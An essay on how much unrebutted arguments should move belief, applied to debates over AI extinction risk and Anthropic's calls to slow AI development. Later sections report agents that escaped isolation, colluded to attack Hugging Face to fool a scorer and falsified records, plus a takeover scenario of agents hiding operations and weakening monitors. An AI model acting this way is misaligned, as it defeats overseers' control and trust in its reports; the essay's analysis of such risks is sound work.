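According to Simpson's *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone* (2024), Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that Harman's solution is incomplete. Weak evidence can slightly lower a person's confidence without destroying her knowledge. She then still knows that the evidence is misleading, yet Harman's solution requires her to respond to it. This conflicts with a principle Lasonen-Aarnio calls Entitlement, that people may disregard evidence they know is misleading.

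Simpson keeps Entitlement and rejects an earlier step. In one of his examples, Elena knows from her teacher that there is an exam tomorrow. She realises that if a trustworthy friend told her the exam was off, she would have no good reason to think the friend mistaken. So she knows there is an exam, but she is not in a position to know that all evidence against it would be misleading.

In the second half of his book, Fantl relies on a principle close to Entitlement when he says that people should usually be unwilling to lower their confidence in response to an argument they know is misleading. This principle holds only if knowing something means being certain of it. Otherwise, finding no flaw in the argument should usually lower a person's confidence a little, even if she still knows the argument is misleading.

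### Objections from reviewers

Reviewers of Fantl's book have mostly questioned what allows an amateur to keep his belief. One of them, like Ballantyne, thought the agreement of experts does. In the reviewer's example, a reader cannot answer a philosopher's argument against the law of non-contradiction, which says that no statement is both true and false. The reader still knows the law is true because most logicians reject the argument, and he would lose that knowledge if he did not know what logicians thought.

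This seems right about most controversial subjects, and it can be expressed through the prior. If a reader starts with a probability of 0.1% for a contradiction because of the agreement among logicians, a likelihood ratio of 1.75 raises it only to 0.17%. If he starts at 10% because he knows nothing about their opinion, the same ratio raises it to 16%.

The same reviewer worried that Fantl's view encourages people to avoid evidence. Fantl agrees that someone who heard many historians testify on television that Washington was not the first US president would no longer know that he was. The reviewer replied that, by Fantl's principles, the viewer ought to change the channel before they speak. But changing the channel would not protect his belief, because once he knows what the historians are about to say, he has most of the evidence that their testimony would give him and should already be less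 confident.

Another reviewer thought the book leaves readers to choose between dogmatism and scepticism. He suggested that if closed-mindedness about ordinary controversies seems unacceptable, the mistake may be to suppose that people know the answers. But someone who is 90% confident of an answer doesn't have to choose either position. They can say what they think is probably true and how much an argument would change their mind.

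McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, accepts much of this but objects to Fantl's ethical advice. Fantl thinks it is often wrong to discuss an argument one has no intention of accepting, because the discussion tends to be either deceptive or useless. McCormick describes a friend who lost his job, spent months online and began to repeat QAnon conspiracy claims. She thinks someone with no intention of adopting those beliefs can still listen, try to understand how he came to hold them and help him reconsider, without lying to him. Fantl replied that this is possible but difficult. The friend wants a point-by-point discussion with someone who might be persuaded, and he may stop listening if he learns that the other person's mind is closed.

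Peters, Turner and Battaly have since defended a position close to Fantl's. Their paper *Intellectual Humility Without Open-Mindedness* recommends that people respond to extremist views they know are false by admitting their own intellectual limitations while remaining unwilling to change their minds about those views. In terms of odds, a reader can admit that he often misses flaws and still have a prior so low that the argument barely changes his opinion. But this is justified only if he has good grounds for the prior.

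### When the prior rests on the same kind of argument

The reader's prior may itself come from arguments he could not refute. If failing to find a flaw in a new book is only weak evidence for its conclusion, then the same is true of the book that gave him his present opinion.

Fantl answers by distinguishing an argument's content from its appearance. An archaeologist who can judge radiocarbon dates may use the dates themselves as first-order evidence. If she can't assess an argument, she has only the weaker evidence that she found no flaw in it.

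The reply works for the archaeologist but often fails for her readers. Suppose someone accepts the standard chronology because a schoolbook persuaded him with evidence from ancient king lists. He could not judge that evidence then, and he can't judge the outsider's eclipse records now. If he treats the king lists as first-order evidence but the eclipse records as just an argument he happens to find convincing, he is favouring the book he read first. Fantl concedes that the objection may succeed in some cases, and says, for instance, that newcomers to a subject should often distrust their own exciting arguments, even after checking them.

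Fantl also considers breaking the tie by looking at the history of similar arguments. Josephine Ross, for example, noted that opponents of interracial marriage had appealed to the welfare of future generations, as opponents of same-sex marriage did later. Fantl finds this convincing but worries that the method proves too much, since opponents of abortion also compare arguments for abortion with old arguments for slavery. A list of failed arguments also leaves out similar ones whose conclusions turned out to be true.

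A reader can test himself by applying the same discount to the arguments behind his present opinion. Suppose he thought the new and standard chronologies equally likely until he read the schoolbook, and then lowered the new one to 10%. He therefore gave the schoolbook a ratio of 9. Now he gives the outsider's book a ratio of only 1.75, because he catches only half of the flaws in books about ancient history, and raises the new chronology to 16%. But if he was no better at catching flaws in the schoolbook, he should have given it a ratio of only 1.75 as well. The schoolbook would then have lowered the new chronology from 50% to 36%, and the outsider's book would have brought it back to 50%.

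If the 10% came instead from agreement among archaeologists he had good reason to trust, he could keep it, because he would not be relying on his own ability to judge king lists. If several sources contributed to his opinion, he can reduce just the part that came from arguments he couldn't assess.

He can also imagine having read the same books in the opposite order. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so the reading order should make no difference unless he learned something from an earlier book that helped him judge a later one. The young Alexander, who believed each book about Velikovsky until he read the next, gave too much weight to the last one he read. A dogmatist may instead give too much weight to the first.

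### Several arguments at once

Five arguments that each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 can be strong evidence together. If they are independent, their combined ratio is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which raises a prior of 10% to 46%. Someone who dismissed each one as too weak to matter would still be at 10%.

Independence here means that, whether H is true or false, the survival of one argument does not make the others more likely to survive. Suppose that each of five arguments for a late date gets past the reader 60% of the time if the date is right and 40% of the time if it is wrong. That gives the first argument a ratio of 1.5. If all five rely on the same eclipse record, a reader who missed a mistake in the record the first time will probably miss it again. Once the first argument has survived, each of the others might survive 98% of the time if the date is right and 96% of the time if it is wrong.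 Together the other four multiply the odds by only (0.98/0.96)⁴, or about 1.09. The combined ratio is about 1.6, and the reader should move from 10% to 15%. (All these rates are invented.)

To combine arguments, the reader should estimate the ratio for each one given the arguments he has already counted. It helps to ask whether a single discovery, such as a mistranslation in the eclipse record, would undermine several of them. Arguments that share no premises can still be dependent because the same reader judges them all. If he can't judge statistics, he may miss the flaws in five statistical arguments that each use different data.

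Weak arguments can also add up against a belief that someone thinks he knows to be true. Suppose he is 99% sure that H is false and meets ten independent arguments for H that he cannot rebut, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.75. Their combined ratio is about 269, so his probability for H should rise from 1% to 73%. If he ignored each argument because he thought he knew it was misleading, it would stay at 1%.

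But this reader must also count the arguments for H that he thought he had refuted, each of which has a ratio of 0.55 for him. If there were also ten of these, the combined ratio for all twenty arguments is about 0.7, and the probability of H should fall slightly below 1%. People who remember only the arguments they couldn't answer will overestimate the case for H.

When unrebutted arguments support opposite conclusions, the reader should compare their ratios. Suppose he is good at judging the inscriptions cited for H but less good at judging the pottery cited against it, so that the first argument favours H by 7.15 and the second favours its denial by 1.75. If the two arguments are independent, the combined ratio is 7.15/1.75, or about 4.1 in favour of H, which raises a prior of 10% to 31%.

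If the two ratios are equal, they cancel and leave him at his prior. McGrath compares someone who prefers her own argument in a moral dispute with someone who simply trusts her own judgement of a shade of green over another person's. The comparison is a good reason not to give one's own argument a higher ratio without evidence. But both people needn't move to 50%, because each may have other evidence. Mill's suspension of judgement is the right response to evenly matched arguments only if the two conclusions were equally probable beforehand.

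### Belief and action

A person can think a claim is almost certainly false and still have good reason to act as if it might be true. For example, a homeowner might think there is a 0.1% chance that his old wiring will cause a fire. A neighbour offers an argument that it will, and the homeowner can't rebut it. With a likelihood ratio of 7.15, he should raise the probability to 0.7%. A fire would cost him £200,000, rewiring the house would cost £1,000, and a reliable inspection would cost £300.

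Before he heard the argument, his expected loss from doing nothing was £200, less than the price of an inspection. Now it is about £1,400, so even rewiring the house without an inspection would be cheaper on average. An inspection is better still, because it would probably show that he doesn't need to rewire. He should call an electrician, although he is still 99.3% sure that the wiring is safe.

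This example seems to conflict with Fantl's claim that people should act on what they know. If the homeowner knows that the wiring is safe, he has no reason to pay for an inspection. But Fantl does not set a fixed level of support for knowledge, so he could say the homeowner does not know this well enough to skip the inspection. Either way, the homeowner has to compare the cost of the inspection with the probability of a fire and the harm it would do.

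The neighbour's estimate of the damage may also be wrong. If he says that a fire would destroy the whole street, the homeowner should give that claim its own probability rather than multiply the 0.7% by the value of every house. Otherwise anyone could justify any precaution by describing a large enough disaster. The homeowner should also consider whether the precaution could do harm, since a careless electrician could make safe wiring dangerous.

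## Applying the procedure to arguments about AI risk

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an artificial intelligence far more capable than people would kill us all. Yudkowsky also wrote the warning about the clever arguer and his two boxes. Both men work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. By contrast, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect people to stay in control of it. Few readers can check every step of either case, and a fair reader has to discount both in the same way.

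### The argument for extinction

The conclusion is conditional. If anyone builds a superintelligence, meaning an AI that is better than humans at almost every kind of thinking, with anything like present methods and understanding, then everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky and Soares reach it in roughly five steps:

1. Engineers grow modern AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, and nobody can read its goals from the numbers.
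2. A system that grows in this way will want things its makers did not intend. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people invented contraception.
3. Whatever the system wants, it could almost always get more of it by using the resources that keep humans alive.
4. It would win the conflict. Nobody can say how, just as a beginner can't predict a chess program's moves but can predict that he will lose.
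5. Nobody gets a second try. Safety methods that worked on weaker systems must work the first time on one that is strong enough to kill everyone.

A reader has to decide which conclusion to test. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents the book's thesis as a claim that we lose control by default. The author of a sympathetic *Book Review* on LessWrong is less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares and would say only that everyone *probably* dies. Both claims are weaker than the book's title, so they deserve higher priors. All three depend on somebody building a superintelligence, which may never happen, so none is a forecast of extinction. Someone who gives a 27% chance that everyone dies if a superintelligence is built by present methods, and an even chance that somebody will build one that way, should put extinction by this route at about 14%.

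### Critics and replies

A reviewer for Lawfare admired the persuasive prose but thought the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to align an AI (to give it the goals its makers intend), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, had raised a doubt about alignment years before, when the main texts were Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), he noted that those texts emphasise how complicated human preferences are, but objected that engineers already train systems to do complicated things nobody can specify, such as recognising faces or flying a helicopter. MIRI's side usually replies that an AI could understand our preferences perfectly and not care about them. This answers Garfinkel's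 objection as he put it, but it does not settle whether rewarding a system for good behaviour can make it care, and much of the present disagreement is about that.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a different criticism in a January 2026 essay. He wrote that the pessimists make a "hidden assumption" that a powerful AI would pursue one narrow goal and nothing else. In the LessWrong discussion *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a commenter replied that the pessimists had reached this conclusion by careful argument. If the commenter is right, Amodei's objection does not count towards r, because reporting a missing premise counts as finding a flaw only if the premise is missing.

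The most developed debate is about whether mild failures will come before extreme ones. In the 2020 interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, of the Future of Humanity Institute, put the chance of a very large, sudden jump in AI capabilities below 10%, a number he called somewhat made up. If progress is gradual, he said, developers will see mild failures first and can learn by trial and error. The interviewer, Howie Lempel, raised a common reply, that a superintelligent AI would know better than to give any warning. Garfinkel answered that less capable systems would be worse at deceiving people, and people would notice. He mentioned a simulated robot hand that had learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The fifth step is Yudkowsky and Soares's answer. They accept that engineers can learn from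 weak systems but deny that the lessons will carry over to a system that can kill them.

Other reviewers complained about the book itself. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it more accessible than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writings but much less coherent, with premises they never fully explain. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a listener called the book's first two parts the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience, but he was not persuaded because it didn't address counterarguments he thought crucial. A reader who finds a gap in a popular book may have found a flaw in the argument or only in that version of it, so he should read a longer version before recording a rebuttal.

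Replies need checking too, because a reader who knows only that critics objected and somebody replied has learned little about which criticisms survived. The philosopher William MacAskill criticised the book and received a long answer, *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thought the answer misunderstood his views, but he conceded that he had worded one sentence badly and said that having the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable.

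Because these exchanges are public, someone who has read only the book has not made a real attempt to refute it. E should now be "I have read both sides and still think the argument is unrebutted". A reader who still accepts even one serious criticism after reading the reply to it has not observed E.

### Three readers

Suppose that s is 0.6, a is 0.1 and c is 0.9. These are illustrations, but c should be high. Yudkowsky has been making versions of this case for more than twenty years, so the book is in effect the best of many drafts. With these values the formula for deductive arguments reduces to 0.4 + 0.6/(1 − r), and three readers who all observe E get these results:

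| Reader | r | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 0.1 | 1.07 | 1.1% | 11% | 52% |
| Well-read amateur | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6% | 15% | 62% |
| Specialist | 0.8 | 3.4 | 3.3% | 27% | 77% |

The newcomer should hardly change their probability estimate. If the amateur or the specialist instead thinks a critic has found a real flaw, the likelihood ratio is about 0.5, and a probability of 10% falls to between 5% and 6%.

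Perhaps nobody is the specialist in the last row, because the argument covers three areas. Machine-learning researchers are best placed to judge how training produces goals, and evolutionary biologists can say whether the comparison with natural selection is apt. Whether an AI could defeat humanity is a question about computer security, biology, logistics and war. What will happen first depends on how technologies develop and how governments and companies respond, which economists and historians study. Suppose a flaw is equally likely to be in any of the three areas, and a machine-learning researcher catches 80% of flaws in her own area and 10% of those in the other two. Her overall r is then about 0.33, and her ratio is 1.3 instead of 3.4.

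Three such experts, one from each area, would do better. If they work independently and each wrongly faults 10% of good arguments, they will catch about 84% of flaws, but 27% of good arguments will draw an objection from at least one of them. If none of them finds a flaw, the ratio is 3.4, the same as for the imaginary specialist. A lay reader can approximate this by looking for one competent critic in each area rather than five in the same area, who may all miss the same flaw.

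The next table takes the amateur, who starts at 10%, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1% to 50% | 1.6 | 1.6% to 62% |
| r | 0.1 to 0.8 | 1.07 to 3.4 | 11% to 27% |
| c | 1 to 0.5 | 1.5 to 2.6 | 14% to 22% |
| s | 0.3 to 0.9 | 1.3 to 1.9 | 13% to 17% |
| a | 0.4 to 0 | 1.2 to 1.7 | 12% to 16% |
| m | 0.4 to 0 | 1.1 to 1.6 | 11% to 15% |

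The prior matters most, followed by r. The effect of m looks small here but is much larger for a skilled reader. Yudkowsky and Soares support their premises with analogies and other evidence short of proof, so a good argument of this kind could exist even if the conclusion were false. If m is 0.2, the specialist's ratio falls from 3.4 to 1.9.

A prior taken from a survey of AI researchers may already reflect the argument being assessed. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or more. Alexander, who once sided with the professors of archaeology against Velikovsky, again relies on experts rather than on the argument that persuades him. Many of these researchers had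 probably heard some version of Yudkowsky's argument before they answered, so a reader who adopts their 10% and then multiplies the odds by 1.6 for the same argument counts part of it twice. The survey question also was not conditional on who builds what, and researchers who are willing to answer such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues.

### The argument that AI is a normal technology

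According to Aalborg University's summary for students, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's effects will unfold gradually over decades and that existing institutions are sufficient to keep humans in control. They do not think the effects will be small, and they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main premise in *AI as Normal Technology* is that inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt those products happen at different speeds. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, they think adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators hold it back. They also think exam-style tests of AI models are poor predictors of economic impact. In slides based on the paper, Narayanan describes a "big gap between models and products". Their last important premise is that superintelligence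 is "incoherent as usually conceptualized", as the paper's outline puts it. They therefore discuss how people and advanced AI will divide up work, and recommend making society resilient to accidents and misuse.

Alexander, one of the essay's critics, denied in a rebuttal that adoption has to be slow. An individual can start using a chatbot long before an employer or a regulator approves it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post, repeats many of Alexander's points, as its writer found, and suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people, the writer included, would like it to be true. This may help explain why a reader has heard of the essay, but it is not evidence about whether technologies spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor published a companion guide in September 2025 to clarify their position.

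A more serious objection is that slow adoption in hospitals does not slow the companies that make AI, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works. Amodei (2026) claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. If that is right, adoption may follow invention very quickly in the one industry where it matters most. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that even if methods improve faster, they still have to pass through products and institutions before they change the rest of the world. The reader needs evidence about both claims that neither side's general argument provides.

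By the standard that some reviewers applied to Yudkowsky and Soares, this essay has a similar gap. Narayanan and Kapoor say they want to set out a worldview and have not tried to answer every counterargument. They thank readers for extensive feedback on their drafts, and the essay circulated widely, so there is no good reason to give it a lower c than the book. With s, a and c unchanged, the three ratios are again 1.07, 1.6 and 3.4. A reader who initially thought the essay's conclusion was 60% likely should end at about 62%, 71% or 84%.

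The two conclusions can both be true, so these ratios do not simply cancel those for the book. For example, AI could remain a normal technology for forty years, and a superintelligence could kill everyone in the forty-first. To compare the arguments, a reader has to restate both as evidence about a single claim, such as "AI will kill everyone within fifty years".

Suppose an economist and a machine-learning researcher both start by giving this claim a 10% probability, and neither can rebut either argument. The economist has an r of 0.8 for the essay and 0.1 for the book, so she should multiply the odds by 1.07/3.4 and end at about 3%. The researcher, who is good at judging the book and bad at judging the essay, should multiply them by 3.4/1.07 and end at about 26%. Neither has made a mistake, but once they compare their assessments, each should adopt the other's ratio for the argument the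 other is better at judging, which returns both to 10%.

### Motives on every side

*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, says the only question that matters about the book is whether its central claim is correct. An arguer's motives can't answer that question, but they help a reader estimate how many drafts he tried and whether he would have argued for the conclusion anyway.

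MIRI's present work rests on the view that superintelligence would be dangerous, and the institute would lose much of its purpose if its leaders changed their minds. According to Alexander's *Book Review*, MIRI thinks the public might turn against AI if someone presented the case clearly and without ambivalence, while more moderate campaigners think caution works better. Both sides sincerely hold their positions, but MIRI also chose its tone for its effect on the public, so the book's lack of hedging is not a measure of how strong its evidence is.

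Critics of the alarm also have interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written a sceptical book, *AI Snake Oil*, and announced that they would expand the essay into their next one. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, says he is not worried, and Alexander notes that he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. A scholar known for deflating exaggerated claims has as much to lose by changing sides as a pessimist does.

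Employees who resign make a sacrifice that a reader can measure. Alexander lists Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions. Their departures are strong evidence that they mean what they say, but weaker evidence that they are right, because a reader hears about the few who leave and not about the many who stay. Those who stay don't necessarily think AI is safe, however. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that days after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the danger above 10% within ten years.

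### One statement, two readings

The motives of people who both sell AI and warn about it are the hardest to interpret. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed that every leading company admit outside evaluators and give them the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

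This could be read as a statement against interest, since Anthropic makes its money from better models. President Trump used a version of this argument for the opposite purpose. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The columnist replied by citing the economist George Stigler's theory that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit.

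Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, takes the second reading. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, was preparing to sell shares to the public and did not delay the sale. He says all of the proposals would benefit Anthropic. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that expensive rules would fall hardest on new companies, and Trent describes talk of existential risk as Anthropic's marketing department. Karpf concedes that people tend to see in the essay whatever they already believed about its author.

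A reader who can't tell whether calling for a slowdown would hurt or help Anthropic can still calculate how much the call counts as evidence. Suppose H, the claim that AI has become dangerous enough for companies to slow down, has a prior probability of 10%. The rates that follow are invented. If the call would hurt Anthropic a lot, its chief executive might make it 30% of the time when H is true and 3% of the time when H is false, a ratio of 10. If the call would help Anthropic, he might make it 60% of the time when H is true and 50% of the time when H is false, a ratio of 1.2. A reader who thinks these two cases equally likely should average the rates rather than the ratios. The averages are 45% and 26.5%, a ratio of 1.7, which raises the probability of H from 10% to 16%. The self-serving case affects the result more because it makes the call likely even when H is false.

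Alexander answers the cynics with dates. Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he was already worrying that an arms race would make companies careless. So he did not invent the worry to sell shares. But someone who has held a view for thirteen years will probably keep repeating it, so a reader learns little when he does. His change of view on slowing down is more informative. Amodei now says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to learn much from. In January 2026 he was still criticising "doomerism" for language that reminded him of religion or science fiction, though SiliconANGLE (2026) also quotes him as saying that real danger was considerably closer than in 2023. By September he wanted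 to slow down.

Alexander also argues that experts with no tie to the big companies are just as worried as those inside. The survey supports this. Hinton, one of his examples, fits less well, since he worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to warn about AI.

Actions are usually better evidence than essays because they require giving more up. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law and described steps Anthropic had already taken. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Amodei described the company's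 voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic had sold its first public shares earlier that month at $83, and Parekh reports that the price rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. If investors had expected the delay to be very expensive, the price should have fallen. One morning's trading can have many causes, but the rise makes it harder to treat the delay as a great sacrifice.

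Some people on the safety side distrust Amodei for another reason. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a blogger who thinks the risks are much greater than Amodei does observes that Amodei has to believe careful management can make them very small, because otherwise he could not justify building the technology. His position gives him reasons both to sound alarmed and not to sound too alarmed, so a reader can't correct for it by moving the estimate in only one direction.

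### What the agents did in July 2026

One of the two reasons Amodei gave for his call was a break-in by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing thousands of agents on computer security exercises when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research.

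*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack. The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had received exercises that were accidentally impossible. They joined the attack although they recognised it was outside their task, and some risked failing their own exercises to help the group. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7% of the records the researchers evaluated contained falsified entries, all of them small.

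The discount on persuasive reasoning does not remove this evidence, because accepting it depends on trusting witnesses, whom a reader can check in ordinary ways, and not on judging a chain of subtle premises. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own account of how its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and a company has little reason to invent such a story about itself.

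The witnesses have limits, most of which they state themselves. They spent six days at OpenAI, missed a small part of the activity and relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous records. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes their admission that these agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers". OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR was not paid for the work but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. On LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation* objected that the researchers had no access to the model responsible for 95% of the activity and had used one of the misbehaving models to analyse the records.

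METR also has a motive to soften its findings, because it depends on good relations with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. But METR has a motive to exaggerate too. The American Conservative points to its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister, and Anthropic gains if the public takes such incidents seriously. Neither motive makes it likely that 700 agents did not attack Hugging Face.

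The step from the attack to catastrophe is an argument, which Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, gave as her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She thinks another jump of similar size in cooperation, ambition and deceit could lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that they will probably be able to do so within six months. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems that monitor them. As the company handed them more of its work, they could gain control of its AI development, and by then governments and armies might depend on the company's AI systems.

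Cotra calls this route plausible and says the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover compared with the cheating known six months earlier. That phrase is hard to convert into a probability. If her story has five steps and each has a 70% chance given the ones before, the whole story has a 17% chance. If each step has a 90% chance, the whole story has a 59% chance. A reader who asks only whether each step sounds plausible will not notice the difference between 17% and 59%. Other routes to a takeover would add to its total probability.

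An observation can support one premise strongly and the conclusion only a little. Suppose a reader thinks extinction requires that trained systems acquire goals nobody intended (60%), that those goals lead them to get rid of us (50%) and that they succeed (50%), each given the ones before. The probability that all three are true is 15%. If the attack raises the first figure to 90%, that probability rises to about 23%. The attack provides much less evidence about whether such systems could defeat humanity.

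People who expected no catastrophe could also have expected an attack like the one in July. Garfinkel predicted in 2020 that gradual progress would produce milder forms of deception before dangerous ones, and the July attack did little damage and hurt nobody. On his account, developers can learn from early failures of this kind. Cotra fears that later agents will hide better and that there may not be another warning this clear. Narayanan and Kapoor could treat the attack as an ordinary security failure, and one commenter on Cotra's post asked why OpenAI had not simply disconnected the computers. But the failure happened at a leading company before any regulator or customer was involved, which counts against relying on slow adoption for protection.

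### Writers who discounted arguments they could not refute

Some people who worry about AI have applied the discount to their own side's arguments. In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel said that the published case for an AI catastrophe rested on abstract concepts and thought experiments, such as the factory AI that turns all the world's resources into paperclips. He granted that these have some force but said it was unclear how strong the evidence from them is. He did not claim to have refuted them, and he said that he was not a technical expert and that his own concerns were not decisive.

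Garfinkel also refused to treat the lack of refutations as support. Few sceptical experts had engaged with the writing point by point, and many AI researchers who came across a summary of the case found it implausible. He thought their reaction deserved weight, although they had not explained it. In the procedure's terms, he thought critics would rarely read the argument, find a flaw and publish it, so he learned little from their silence.

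The replies largely accepted this. Someone who takes the risk seriously wrote in *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* that "We have no good critics." The writer thought researchers such as LeCun and Andrew Ng found the arguments so obviously wrong that they would not spend time on them. A commenter on the post added that a lack of informed criticism is strong evidence for "2 + 2 = 4", which many people use, but may be weak evidence for a claim that few people know or care about.

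Both criticism and answers to it have since become easier to find. After the 2020 interview, one listener recorded 80 minutes of video in response and announced it in *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments*. Others replied that people had applied the classic arguments too literally, but that the arguments contained some truth, which newer versions had kept. If so, a flaw in a classic argument lowers the probability of its conclusion less than it would if the newer versions depended on the same flaw.

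Garfinkel said that if the people judging these arguments had failed to notice important problems in the classic case until recently, they should worry about their ability to assess new arguments too. This is an estimate of r from a past record, and it applies to readers of Cotra's story as much as to readers of *Superintelligence*. He had also proposed a warning sign he called "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons for that interest change.

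The reasons given for worrying about AI have changed since 2018. In the classic story, one system suddenly became superintelligent and pursued a simple goal. Amodei and Cotra now describe many agents of moderate ability that cooperate. This change may be drift, or people may have revised their reasons as they learned how AI systems behave. A reader can test this by checking whether people who stopped believing the old story lowered their estimates of the risk at that point, and raised them again only when the new story appeared. Similarly, a sceptic who expected AI to remain easy to control should be able to say what the agents would have had to do in July to change his mind.

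Garfinkel did not conclude that people should stop working on AI safety. He thought that the work had at least a plausible chance of improving the long-run future, that fewer than a hundred people were doing it with that aim, and that most other causes offered less.
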